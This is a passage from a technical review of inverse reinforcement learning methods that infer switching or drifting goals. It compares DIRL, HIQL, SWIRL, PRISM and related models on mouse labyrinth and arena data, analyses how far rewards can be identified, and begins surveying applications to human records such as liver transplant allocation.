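Before fitting real data, an analyst should test the whole procedure, including the choice of $K$, on a simulated agent that switches among a few invented goals. Wang and colleagues follow this order, moving from simulations with known rewards to mouse behaviour. The simulated data should have as few trajectories as the real recording and include cases designed to mislead. For example, simulating an agent that has only one goal but tires over time tests whether the procedure wrongly reports two.

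After fitting the real recording from many starting points, the analyst can simulate new data from the fitted model, so that the true goals are known, and fit the simulated data in the same way. If a goal is missing from the second fit or has a different reward map, the recording was probably too short to support it. Passing this test shows that the procedure is self-consistent, but the real mouse may still differ from the model.

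The comparison with a fixed reward should use the same solver. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* reports that HIQL predicted better than DIRL in its grid even when both had only one goal, and attributes this to HIQL's reward solver, so part of HIQL's lead did not come from switching. The fixed reward also needs enough features to describe the agent's situation. The reviewer who questioned log-likelihood also suspected that a single reward did badly in Nguyen and colleagues' grids because it had too few features. Nguyen and colleagues agreed that more features would sometimes make one reward sufficient, but said they were interested in the cases where they would not. For a mouse, a fair comparison would be a fixed reward whose state includes whether the animal has drunk on this trip.

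The last check is to compare the fit with an outside event. In the labyrinth, Ke and colleagues found that visits to the water port came near the end of "water" segments, although they had not told the model where the port was. This is reassuring, but the visits are part of the trajectories that the model segmented, so a signal that was not used in the fit is a stronger test. For the mice in the empty arena, Ke and colleagues compared each goal's reward map with dopamine levels in the brain. The correlations for the five goals ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, and the team highlighted the two highest, 0.40 and 0.48. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers a distribution for each reward instead of a single number, reports a correlation of around 0.3 on data from the same experiment, which accounts for about 9% of the variation.

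With five goals, one or two may match the signal by chance. The analyst should decide in advance which goals ought to match it, report the results for all of them, and repeat the comparison after shifting the signal by random amounts of time. Shifting preserves the signal's pattern over time but breaks its alignment with the behaviour, so the repeated comparisons show how large a correlation chance alone would produce.

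## What the methods found in mice, and whether goals drift or jump

Most of what these methods have shown about animals comes from a single experiment. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected an ordinary mouse cage to a maze of tunnels. They left each of twenty mice alone there in the dark for seven hours while an infrared camera filmed the maze from below. The tunnel from the cage forks, and each branch forks again, for six levels of forks in total. This makes 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes.

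Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day and could get it only from a port at one of the dead ends. A poke with the nose released one drop, after which the port stayed dry for 90 seconds. The other ten had water in the cage and none in the maze. (Rosenberg and colleagues left out one mouse that hardly entered the maze. It must have belonged to this second group, since all ten thirsty mice found the port.)

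Each thirsty mouse found the port within 2,000 seconds, and after about ten drops the typical mouse could take the shortest route, which needs six correct turns in a row. Late in the night, about 75% of trips from the entrance to the port had no wrong turn, and the fastest took two seconds. Both groups kept exploring all night, and the animals spent an average of 46% of their time in the maze. Anyone watching the videos could guess at three motives: drinking, going home and looking around. An IRL method has to recover them from the sequence of nodes, without knowing where the water is.

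### Water, home and exploration

Ashwood and colleagues fitted DIRL to 200 runs by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others, chosen because they were similar and recorded in one-second steps. For the thirsty mice they recovered a water map and a home map, and a third map only repeated the water map. The port was the most rewarding place at the start of a run, and home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice the port was worth no more than an average place, as expected, since it gave them nothing. The fit for these mice had a home map and an "explore" map. The explore map spread rewards over much of the maze, with a high value at one node near the entrance and a very low value at home.

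HIQL gave similar results for the same runs. For the thirsty mice, HIQL with two goals found a "thirsty" policy that led straight to the port and a "tired" policy that led back to the entrance. For the other mice, it found an "exploring" goal and a "tired" one. At each step, these mice were more likely to drop "exploring" than to keep it, and once tired they tended to stay tired until the run ended.

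Both papers attribute the thirsty mice's change of goal to drinking. Ashwood and colleagues mention satiation and fatigue, and the HIQL paper says that the mice return as they obtain enough water. This is doubtful because the runs lasted only about 20 seconds and the port gave one drop per 90 seconds, so a mouse could drink at most once per run. A simpler explanation is that the port had just run dry. Thirst may well have declined over the night, but neither fit could show it, because both models treat each run separately, with nothing carried over from the last.

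Ke and colleagues used 238 trajectories of 500 steps from the night's recordings, or 119,000 moves in total, about thirty times as many as DIRL's selection. SWIRL recovered water, home and explore goals, and its history-dependent rewards reflect the dry port. Under the water goal, arriving at the port was highly rewarding wherever the mouse came from. Under the explore goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was 0.7 for arriving there, 0.4 for staying and 1.0 for leaving. The "home" reward peaked at the central junction rather than in the cage. Mice also pass through that junction when they cross between halves of the maze, so some "home" segments may have nothing to do with going home.

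Sheng and colleagues found the same three goals when they fitted PRISM to the same trajectories. They say these match the goals from both SWIRL and DIRL, but DIRL produced an explore map only for the mice with free access to water, not for the thirsty mice. The smoothness penalties also helped make PRISM's segments coherent, so segment length depends on the settings as well as on the mouse.

In 2024 Jha and Pillow, who had both worked on DIRL, moved to a switching model with Geadah. Their paper, *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls it discrete dynamic IRL (dDIRL). The model has a fixed matrix of switching probabilities, a prior that favours keeping the current goal, and another that favours similar rewards at neighbouring places. They fitted it separately to each of the ten thirsty mice, using 6,600 to 19,000 one-second steps per animal.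 Prediction typically stopped improving at three goals. Every mouse had a water-seeking goal, usually active for less than half its time in the maze. Some mice had two distinct patterns of exploration, while others had one main pattern and used their remaining goal only occasionally. A model fitted to all ten mice together would have to average over these differences or use an extra goal to represent them.

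| Method | Data from the thirsty mice | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| DIRL | 200 selected runs of about 20 steps | water, home |
| HIQL | the same 200 runs | "thirsty", "tired" |
| SWIRL | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | water, home, explore |
| PRISM | the same 238 trajectories | water, home, explore |
| dDIRL | about 15,000 steps per mouse, each mouse fitted separately | water, plus two used mainly for exploring |

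Every row describes the same ten mice, so the agreement is reassuring about the methods but is not a replication. The reward maps also match their labels only loosely. Wang and colleagues drew idealised maps with one rewarded place for water, one for home and a flat reward for exploration. The maps they inferred from discrete water, home and explore segments correlated with these at only about 0.4.

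"Explore" is the least well supported of the three goals. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that local turning rules largely explain how the mice search, without requiring a memory of places visited. An IRL method would have to express a turning habit as a reward. A habit of seldom doubling back, for example, depends on where the mouse has just been, so expressing it takes a reward on the last two nodes, not just the present one. This may partly explain why SWIRL's predictions kept improving as Ke and colleagues lengthened the history from one node to four. They themselves suggest that a mouse that doesn't know the whole maze relies on its recent path.

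Learning can also look like a change in goals. All the methods in the table assume that the mouse already knows the maze, so they can only account for a sudden gain in skill as a change in what the mouse wants. Rosenberg and colleagues found sudden improvements in at least five of the ten thirsty mice. One mouse discovered the port after 75 seconds in the maze, but its rate of drinking rose fivefold only at 23 minutes. At about 35 minutes it started taking long direct routes to the port from elsewhere in the maze five times as often as before. DIRL's selection left out each mouse's earliest runs, and Jha and colleagues dropped the first 20 minutes because the animals were still learning. But both of this mouse's improvements came after the first 20 minutes, as did one that another mouse made at 43 minutes.

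### The argument for jumps

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* draws the general conclusion from HIQL's better predictions that a step function describes changes in goals better than a smooth curve does. Its own evidence is two comparisons with DIRL, and it also cites earlier work, by a team that included Ashwood and Pillow, in which mice making perceptual decisions alternated between discrete strategies.

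The first uses their barrier grid, in which an agent heading for the far corner has a 30% chance of changing its goal each time it hits a barrier. If it is still travelling at the eighth step, it also has a 50% chance of giving up and heading back. As the number of trajectories grew, HIQL with two goals came close to the true agent's score, while DIRL gained little from a second map. HIQL also matched the true proportion of agents that had given up at each step, whereas DIRL's estimate was too high early on and too low after the eighth step.

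A larger drift size $\sigma$ lets DIRL's weights change faster, but when HIQL's developers tried values from 0.01 to 10, they found little difference once there was enough data. They take this as a sign that DIRL cannot easily imitate a jump. The result may have more to do with DIRL's use of the same weight curves for all agents than with the smoothness of those curves. Agents hit barriers at different steps, so at a given step one may be heading for the far corner while another is heading back. Shared curves cannot represent both, however fast they change. The simulated agent also jumps by design, and the study has no matching simulation of an agent whose goals drift, which would show whether DIRL then outperforms HIQL.

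In the labyrinth, HIQL predicted held-out runs better than DIRL for both groups of mice. Extra goals raised HIQL's score considerably but DIRL's only a little. For the mice with free access to water, extra maps did not improve DIRL's score, although Ashwood and colleagues had found that two maps gave the best score. Each held-out set has only about 40 short runs, so a different split could easily change a result like this. Both methods' scores are also probably a little too high, because held-out scores were used to choose each method's fit or settings.

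Not all of HIQL's lead comes from letting goals jump, since HIQL already led in the grid when each method had a single goal. How much each method improves with a second goal is better evidence, and HIQL improved more. But in the labyrinth, a second goal adds 508 rewards to HIQL, while a second map adds 127 values and about 20 weights to DIRL. HIQL also lets each run change goal at its own time. Its larger improvement could come from the flexibility of the extra rewards or from the individual timing, even if what the mice want changes smoothly.

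A fair test would keep the solver and the form of the reward the same, and vary smoothness and timing separately. The most informative case would be a model in which the reward jumps, but at the same second in every run. If this model predicted as badly as DIRL, the shared timing would explain DIRL's poor predictions.

### How jumps pass for drift, and drift for jumps

Suppose ten mice each make one run in the corridor from the earlier example, where a mouse goes right with probability 0.8 while it wants water and 0.2 once it wants to go home. In the first second, all ten want water. Each second after that, one more mouse switches abruptly and permanently to wanting to go home. DIRL must fit one policy per second to all ten runs. The logarithm of the ratio of that policy's two probabilities gives the fitted difference in value.

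| Second | Mice that still want water | Average probability of going right | Fitted value of right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | −0.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.26 | −1.05 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.20 | −1.39 |

For each mouse, the difference in value drops from 1.39 to −1.39 in a single step. The fitted difference never changes by more than 0.34 in a second, and it crosses zero at the sixth second, much like the crossing in the real data. Smooth weights in DIRL would therefore be expected from mice whose goals jump at different times. The same pattern appears in HIQL's labyrinth results, where the probability of the "thirsty" goal, averaged over runs, falls gradually even though the model allows only jumps.

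If every mouse changed slowly, the average across mice would too, so a sharp step in DIRL's shared weights would be evidence for jumps. Jha and colleagues say that DIRL's fitted rewards did contain discrete switches, and give this as a reason for their new model. Ashwood and colleagues described the same kind of result as the water weight tailing off and the home weight increasing over time. The moment when home overtakes water does not show whether the weights jumped, because two smooth curves also cross at a single moment.

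But a single mouse that turns round sharply may still have preferences that change gradually. Suppose that its preference for heading to the water over heading home, measured as a difference in long-run value, falls steadily from 20 to −20 over a 20-second run. The probability of heading for the water stays above 95% until the difference is down to about 3, and it is below 5% once the difference reaches −3. Nearly the whole change in behaviour therefore takes about three seconds, and it would look even more like a jump in an animal that chose the higher-valued option more consistently.

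Rosenberg and colleagues found, without using an IRL model, that mice left the maze at an essentially constant rate throughout a visit. A memoryless jump would predict this. If the pull of home built up instead, a mouse should become more likely to leave the longer it had been in the maze. The result somewhat favours jumps, but it is not decisive because visits differ. Mice making short visits leave early, so the later data come mostly from slower explorers, and this could hide a rising tendency to leave within each visit.

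Aligning the runs by an event, such as leaving the port, instead of by time since the mouse entered the maze would remove much of the blur in the table above. If goals drift, a mouse's choices should become less consistent around the change, when water and home are worth about the same, whereas if goals jump, its choices should stay as consistent as at any other time. Even at top speed a mouse passes only about nine nodes in three seconds, so the comparison would still need many runs.

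### Two spouts and three strategies

HIQL's developers also applied their method to the two-spout task. Once a mouse had chosen correctly in 75% of its last 15 trials, and had done at least 20 trials, the water moved to the other spout. Models with several goals predicted the choices substantially better than a model with one. The developers settled on three:

- In "exploitation", the mouse mostly stays with a spout that has just paid and leaves one that has not. It chose correctly in 86% of these trials.
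- In "disengaged" trials, it tends to stay after a success but chooses at random after a failure. It was correct 64% of the time.
- In "exploration", it tends to switch spouts whatever happened last, and was correct 56% of the time. These spells were short and came mainly after the water had moved.

The mice were correct in 74% of trials overall, so they must have spent roughly half their trials in exploitation. The three differ in success partly because the model assigns a trial to exploitation when the mouse's choices follow the rule of staying after a success and leaving after a failure. That rule is the best possible one here and goes wrong only when the water has just moved, so trials assigned to exploitation are bound to be mostly correct. A less circular finding is that mice with a higher probability of exploitation just before the water moved also had a higher probability of exploration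 just after. HIQL's developers see this as a sign that mice explore deliberately, when they are attentive and understand the task.

The experiment is weak evidence that goals jump. The developers did not fit a drifting model to the data, so the results show that three policies fit better than one, but not that the mice switched between them abruptly. The water also moved abruptly, which would make almost any attentive animal change its behaviour suddenly. A mouse presumably wants water in all three cases but changes how it searches, which most people would call a change of strategy rather than of goal.

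### Mice in an empty arena

Unlike HIQL's developers, Wang and colleagues argue that natural behaviour is a continuous blend of reusable motifs rather than a series of abrupt switches. On recordings of body posture, MCD distinguished real pairs of posture and movement from mismatched ones better than three other methods, one of which divides behaviour into discrete units. A classifier also predicted human labels of the behaviour more accurately from MCD's weights. But a mouse's body cannot jump from one posture to another, so its movement would be continuous even if its goals were not, and none of the three other methods infers goals. In the labyrinth, Wang and colleagues started from discrete segments and found that most motifs served mainly one goal. This fits separate goals better than blended ones, although starting from discrete segments may have encouraged the result.

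Ke and colleagues used 159 sequences of 300 "syllables" from mice in an empty arena. Syllables are short units of behaviour such as grooming, sniffing or running. The model treats the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action. Three of the five goals were more common early in the sequences. The other two, which strongly reward pausing, became dominant later, in line with earlier findings that these mice slow down over time. So the mix of goals shifted gradually even though the model allows only jumps. The hungry and thirsty mice studied by Richman and colleagues behaved similarly. They made choices in long bouts, and how long each bout persisted depended on their current needs. A mouse may well jump between goals while the probability of each jump drifts, in which case both sides of the dispute are partly right.

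The same recordings include dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain involved in learning and choosing actions. These levels are a useful check on inferred rewards because earlier work had shown that a simulated agent rewarded with the measured dopamine reproduces the mice's sequences of syllables. For SWIRL's five goals, the correlations between inferred reward and average dopamine were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. Nine syllables allow 72 possible changes from one to another, so each correlation rests on at most 72 pairs of values. If these pairs were independent, chance would produce a correlation beyond 0.30 in either direction about once in a hundred tries. The correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 are well above this threshold, and the other three are below it. Many of the pairs share a syllable, so they are not really independent, and the true threshold is higher.

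*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same reward distributions throughout the recording, with no switching. Their averages had a correlation of around 0.3 with average dopamine, while the plain average of SWIRL's five correlations is 0.27. The calculations differ in detail, and weighting SWIRL's average by how often each goal was active might raise or lower it. But these dopamine figures give no reason to prefer five switching rewards to a single fixed one.

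## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a changing reward

Longer recordings and fairer comparisons could settle part of the dispute over drifts and jumps. Other questions would stay open even if an analyst knew the exact probability of every action in every state at every step, because many different reward sequences produce the same behaviour, and behaviour can change without any change in the reward.

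### A changing reward that leaves no trace

A fixed reward is ambiguous by a free function of the state. If the reward may change over time, so may the free function. Let $\Phi_t(s)$ be any number for state $s$ at step $t$, with $\Phi$ equal to zero after the last step. The reward

$$r'_t(s,a)=r_t(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi_{t+1}(s')-\Phi_t(s)$$

then produces the same behaviour as $r_t$ in an agent that knows all its future rewards and plans for their discounted total. ($\Phi$ is the earlier $f$ with its sign reversed.) Cao and colleagues derive this family for tasks with a known number of steps and a known payoff at the end.

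A very small world shows how misleading such a reward can be. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. The agent makes three choices, its discount factor is 0.9, and its true reward is always zero, so it acts at random. Let $\Phi$ for (A, B) be (0, 0) at step 1, (1, 0) at step 2, (0, 1) at step 3 and (0, 0) after the last step. The formula gives these rewards:

| Step | In A, stay | In A, move | In B, stay | In B, move |
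|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

At step 1, ending up in A gives a reward 0.9 higher than ending up in B, wherever the agent starts. At step 2, B has the same advantage over A. Every route has a total discounted reward of zero, even though the table appears to show that the agent wants A first and B next. For example, an agent that starts in A, stays there and then moves to B collects 0.9, then −0.1, then −1, which after discounting is $0.9-0.09-0.81=0$. The agent has no reason to prefer any action, so it still chooses at random, and no amount of data could distinguish the table from a reward of zero.

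Behaviour leaves much more of the reward undetermined when the reward may change. On the 25-cell grid with five actions and 50 steps, a reward for every cell, action and step takes 6,250 numbers. The five action probabilities in a cell must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only four independent numbers per cell and step, or 5,000 in all. That leaves 1,250 numbers undetermined, compared with 25 for a fixed reward in a task without a deadline.

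A deadline can even remove the ambiguity if the reward stays fixed. With one choice left, only the immediate reward matters to the agent. With two left, one step of the future matters as well. Comparing its behaviour at different distances from the deadline separates the effect of immediate rewards from that of future ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this can determine a fixed reward up to a constant. For this, $d+1$ steps are enough if moves always succeed, the agent can stay where it starts, and the furthest state is $d$ steps away. That is nine steps for an agent starting in a corner of the grid. The argument fails once the reward may change at every step, because a change in the reward could explain the same differences in behaviour.

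### Assumptions that narrow the choice

DIRL's assumption that the reward depends only on the state rules out most choices of $\Phi$, as it rules out most choices of $f$ for a fixed reward. The added reward is independent of the action only if $\Phi_{t+1}$ is the same for all states the agent could reach from its current one. In the two-state world, only constants satisfy this condition, so the table above is no longer a candidate. The reward at the first step remains undetermined because the agent collects it before choosing any action.

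For a fixed reward with no deadline, Cao and colleagues work out when the state-only assumption is enough. They link two states if the agent could reach either from the same place in one step. When moves always succeed, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states. They add that the same method covers rewards that change over a fixed number of steps. In the labyrinth, the links would not connect all the states if the mouse had to move at every step. Each move would take it one level up or down the tree of tunnels, so it would alternate between odd and even levels, and a bonus on every even level would not affect its choices. Ashwood and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the mouse stay put.

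An analyst can also use the policy to test the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. On the grid, a state-only reward has to satisfy 100 equations with 25 unknown values, so an arbitrary policy will almost never fit one. With an estimated policy, the equations never hold exactly, so the analyst has to judge whether the mismatch is larger than noise would produce.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay take another approach in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, looking for the sequence of rewards that reproduces a given policy with the fewest switches. Their algorithm uses binary search to find the longest final stretch of steps that a single reward can explain, then repeats this on the earlier steps until it reaches the start. Testing each candidate stretch requires solving a set of linear equations, and the total running time is polynomial in the size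 of the problem. In the two-state world, the algorithm would correctly find a constant reward.

They prove that no other sequence has fewer switches. The proof relies on the fact that whether a single reward can explain a stretch doesn't depend on what the agent expects to gain afterwards. Their argument for this fact changes the reward only at the last step of the stretch, so the reward is no longer constant, but the fact is still true. If the future value changes by $h(s)$, adding $h(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')$ to the reward at every step of the stretch compensates exactly and keeps the reward constant.

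The guarantee covers the number of switches that the behaviour requires, but the agent could have changed its reward more often. The guarantee also assumes that the analyst knows the exact policy. With finite data, Shehab and colleagues accept any reward that fits the estimated log probabilities within a margin of error. They tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps, five switches and ten sets of rewards. They measured how well the inferred segments matched the true ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random labels.

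| Trajectories | Switches found (true number: 5) | Match with the true segments |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The method needs this much data because it estimates a separate policy for each cell at each step. If the agent visits all cells equally often, 200,000 trajectories give 8,000 observations per cell and step. For an action with probability 0.2, the margin on the log probability is then about 0.14. In the simulation, the rewards changed by at most 0.1 to 0.4 at a switch, so a change could easily fall within this margin. The labyrinth data used for SWIRL and PRISM contain 119,000 moves spread over 63,500 combinations of node and step, fewer than two for each. With so little data, the algorithm would probably report no switches. HIQL and SWIRL can work with such recordings because they assume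 that a few goals recur and that the agent follows the same policy whenever a given goal is active.

Shehab and colleagues also try assuming, as DIRL does for its goal maps, that the rewards at all steps are mixtures of a few shared features. If each step's reward forms one column of a matrix, the number of features needed is the rank of that matrix. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a convex substitute that tends to give a low rank. They have no proof here that the answer uses the fewest possible features. The recovered maps were close to the true home and water maps and less noisy than DIRL's, although DIRL had far fewer trajectories to learn from. As with DIRL, many sets of maps give the same rewards, so they aligned the recovered maps with the true ones before comparing them.

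A better test is whether a recovered reward predicts behaviour in an environment new to the agent. Shehab and colleagues learned rewards on an open grid, then predicted what the agent would do after they added barriers. Their reward gave a log-likelihood of −1.252, almost as good as the true reward's −1.250. DIRL scored −1.355 and a single fixed reward −1.324, both worse than the −1.285 from assuming that the agent would keep its old policy. DIRL did beat the old policy on another grid, where some cells tended to trap the agent.

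Observing the agent in a second setting also narrows the choice of rewards, because rewards that cancel in one setting usually don't cancel in another. Suppose a second agent in the two-state world has a discount factor of 0.5. If the table gave its real rewards, the 0.9 for reaching A would outweigh the later penalty of 1, which now counts for only 0.5, and the agent would choose A at step 1 about 60% of the time. If it chose at random instead, the table would be wrong. In general, the reward remains ambiguous if one potential in the first setting and another in the second would alter it in exactly the same way, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to experts who share a reward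 but face different transition probabilities or discount factors.

The two settings must also differ enough. With a discount factor of 0.89, the second agent would choose A 50.2% of the time, which is too close to chance to detect in any realistic recording. Cao and colleagues note more generally that when the settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

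A changing reward adds a further difficulty, because the same rewards must occur at the same steps in both settings. If an experimenter put a new wall in the labyrinth and recorded the mouse again, the detour would delay its drink, and so delay the moment when home becomes more attractive than water. The analyst would then be comparing two different sequences of rewards.

### Agents that see the change coming

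An observer would misread the hidden rewards in the table only because the agent plans for future rewards that differ from its current one. DIRL, HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM compute each policy as if the current reward would last forever. An agent that planned this way, given the rewards in the table, would choose A 71% of the time at step 1 and B 86% of the time at step 2.

This assumption changes which rewards fit the behaviour, but the set of them is as large as before. Each step still has its own free function, which now appears in both terms of $f_t(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f_t(s')$. An analyst who is wrong about how far the agent looks ahead will therefore search the wrong set.

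The most likely result is a wrong date for the change. Suppose the reward in the two-state world depends only on the state and is zero except at step 3, when being in B is worth 2. An agent that foresees this chooses B at step 2 with a probability of 86%, then chooses at random at step 3, when its choice no longer affects any reward. A method that assumes no foresight would conclude that B was worth 2 at step 2 and nothing at step 3, which is the right size of reward but one step too early. In a maze, where an animal may have to set out long before it arrives, the error could be as long as the trip.

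A goal can also look weaker than it is if the agent expects to lose interest in it. Suppose a mouse with a discount factor of 0.9 is ten steps from the water. If it expects to stay thirsty, the water is worth 35% of its full value now. If it expects a 10% chance at each step of losing interest for good, the figure falls to 12%. A method that ignored this expectation would estimate the water reward at about a third of its true size. A lower discount factor could correct the error, but only if the chance of losing interest were the same everywhere.

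A switching model that allowed for foresight would need a different equation for long-run value. For an agent with goal $k$, it would be

$$Q_k(s,a)=r_k(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_j\Lambda_{kj}\,V_j(s')$$

so that the value of the next state is an average over the goals the agent might have when it gets there. The existing methods use $V_k(s')$ alone.

Computing time helps to explain why HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM leave out foresight. They can update each reward separately because the policy for one goal does not depend on the other goals. With foresight, a change in the home reward would also alter how a thirsty mouse behaves, so EM would have to fit all the rewards and switching probabilities together. For DIRL, foresight would reduce computation. Sheng and colleagues point out that DIRL solves a separate planning problem for every step, whereas modelling a mouse that knew its future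 rewards would take only one pass backwards from the end. However, this would require assuming that the mouse knows its whole weight curve in advance.

The no-foresight assumption is reasonable when a change comes as a surprise, as when a driver learns of a toll on the way, or when goals last much longer than it takes to reach them. It is harder to defend for the short labyrinth trips used to fit DIRL, because a practised mouse has travelled to the port and back dozens of times and may well know that it will soon head home. In the transfer test of Shehab and colleagues, the simulated agent knew all its future rewards, so DIRL's poor result may come partly from this assumption rather than from its goal maps.

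### Four explanations for one turn

Suppose the analyst has the right planning assumption and gets a unique answer, in which a mouse's reward moves from water to home. At least four explanations for what happened in the mouse still remain. They may fit the recording equally well but lead to different predictions about what the mouse would do under different conditions. Cao and colleagues recall the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide once policy changes, because people's decision rules change with it.

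The mouse may simply have reached the next step of a plan. If its goal is to be at home after drinking, a single fixed reward can explain both the trip to the port and the return, provided the state records whether it has drunk. The same explanation applies to the robot-arm recordings in which PRISM found approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. An operator whose only aim is to put a cup on a shelf must approach it, grasp it and carry it, though Sheng and colleagues take these phases as a sign that artificial agents switch goals too. Seeing what happens when the cup slips out of the gripper would help to distinguish the two explanations. An operator with that one aim would go back for it, whereas a reward for carrying gives no reason by itself to return.

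A second possibility is that the value of water depends on a bodily state such as thirst. The mouse may always value water highly when thirsty and little when not, so the rule connecting thirst to value stays the same while thirst changes. If so, withholding water should bring the old behaviour back, and letting the mouse drink before the trip should remove it. A mouse could also plan around its thirst, for example by drinking before a long exploration. The switching models leave this out because their agents never choose an action for its effect on their next goal.

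Beliefs can change as well. If water is worth 2 to a mouse that expects to find it with probability $p$, the port is worth $2p$ on average. A fall in $p$ from 1 to 0.25 has the same effect on the mouse's choices as a fall in the value of water from 2 to 0.5, so behaviour at the port reveals only the product. In the labyrinth, a mouse that has learned that the port runs dry after each drop should leave even if it is as thirsty as before. A light that came on when the port refilled would help separate the two explanations, because it would change what the mouse believes without changing how much it wants water. None of the four methods infers what the animal believes about its environment, including the model-free versions of HIQL and SWIRL, which don't require the analyst to specify the transition probabilities. Ashwood and colleagues mention an alternative, inverse rational control, which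 infers an animal's beliefs along with its rewards. The same ambiguity arises when doctors' treatment decisions change over the years, since they may have learned what works and still want the same outcomes for their patients.

Different choices are good evidence of a changed preference only when the stage of the plan, the bodily state and the beliefs are all the same. Few recordings allow that comparison. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a general method for rewards that switch or change gradually with experience. They apply it to mice learning a labyrinth with cues and report how the animals' internal rewards changed as they learned. Beliefs are especially likely to change during learning, so a shift in the fitted rewards may partly reflect what the mice had found out. They also report that mice catching crickets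 switched among a small set of objectives within a trial, but a hunt has phases that serve one aim, so these switches may be stages of a single plan. The fitted models predicted held-out actions in both experiments, but they could do so whether the preference, the beliefs, the bodily state or the stage of the plan had changed.

An agent may foresee that its preferences will change and still judge the future by its present ones. A smoker who wants to quit may expect to want a cigarette tomorrow and throw the packet away today to avoid smoking one. Thirst is different, because a mouse that expects to be thirsty later has reason to prepare for it. Neither the equation for $Q_k$ above nor the shifts by $\Phi_t$ describe the smoker's case, because both assume that the agent values each future moment by the reward it will have then.

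### The goal as a hidden state

If thirst or the stage of a plan belongs in the state, perhaps every goal does. In 2015, a reviewer of a paper by Nguyen and colleagues found their model too complex for the problem and suggested adding a number identifying the current reward function to the state. Nobody can observe that number, so the task would become a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which IRL methods already existed.

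Nguyen and colleagues replied that a POMDP needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. They argued that an analyst could not easily specify such a model for goals or learn it from the recorded trajectories, so the existing methods would not apply.

A stronger reply is that in a POMDP, part of the state is hidden from the agent, which has to act on its beliefs about it. A thirsty mouse presumably doesn't have to infer that it is thirsty, so its goal is hidden only from the analyst. A POMDP is the right description when the mouse itself is uncertain, for instance about whether the port has refilled, which is a case of changing beliefs.

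This objection does not affect the first half of the reviewer's proposal. If each state pairs the mouse's place $s$ with its goal $k$, a single fixed reward function, $R\big((s,k),a\big)=r_k(s,a)$, contains all the separate ones. Whether the mouse has several rewards or one reward with an extra variable is then partly a choice of how to write the model. Ke and colleagues describe SWIRL's setting in much this way, as a decision process with a hidden mode, but note that SWIRL is not formally a POMDP method. Ashwood and colleagues suggest combining hidden modes with IRL for POMDPs as future work.

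The two descriptions do differ in how the agent plans. If the goal is part of the state, an agent that plans in the usual way anticipates changes of goal as it would any other change of state, and the equation for $Q_k$ with the average over goals applies. In the models of Nguyen and colleagues and of Ke and colleagues, the agent plans only for its current goal. An experiment could distinguish the two kinds of planning by making a change of goal predictable. If a tone always sounded ten seconds before food appeared at home, a mouse that anticipated the change might skip a distant drink once it heard the tone, whereas one that planned only for its current goal would set off for the water and turn round when the food arrived. The tone would also carry information about the food, so the experimenter would first have to make sure that every mouse had learned what it meant.

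## What has been tried on people

An experimenter can cue a change in a mouse's goal by sounding a tone before feeding it. Studies of people, however, have mostly relied on existing records, in which nobody noted what the person wanted at each step. Only two of the six records below come with dated outside events that could confirm a change in the person's goal.

| Record | Data | Inferred change | Outside events |
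|---|---|---|---|
| US liver transplants | allocations, 1995–2020 | weight given to blood tests | changes in allocation policy |
| Lake Como dam | daily releases, 1946–2010 | priority of floods, demand and drought | floods and droughts |
| Singapore taxis | 59 trips | detour or direct route | none |
| Robot arm steered by people | short camera recordings | phase of the movement | none |
| Sepsis treatment | 195 hospital visits | when to give antibiotics | none |
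| Public-goods games | 50,390 choices by 2,938 people | cooperating or free-riding | none |

### Changes that outside events can date

When a donor liver becomes available, someone has to choose a patient from the waiting list. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, studied these choices in the United States. They describe each pairing of patient and organ by eight features, including creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) and INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots). Their model treats a change in behaviour as learning. The true value of each feature stays fixed, while the decision-makers' beliefs about it change. At step $t$ the model draws feature weights $\rho_t$ from a bell curve centred on the current belief $\beta_t$, and it chooses patient $a$ with probability

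$$P(a\mid x_t)\;\propto\;e^{\alpha\,\rho_t\cdot x_t(a)}$$

Here $x_t(a)$ lists the features of the pairing, and $\alpha$ sets how consistent the choices are. The model assumes that choices don't affect which organs and patients come next, so it leaves out planning and the long-run values that make rewards so ambiguous in a maze.

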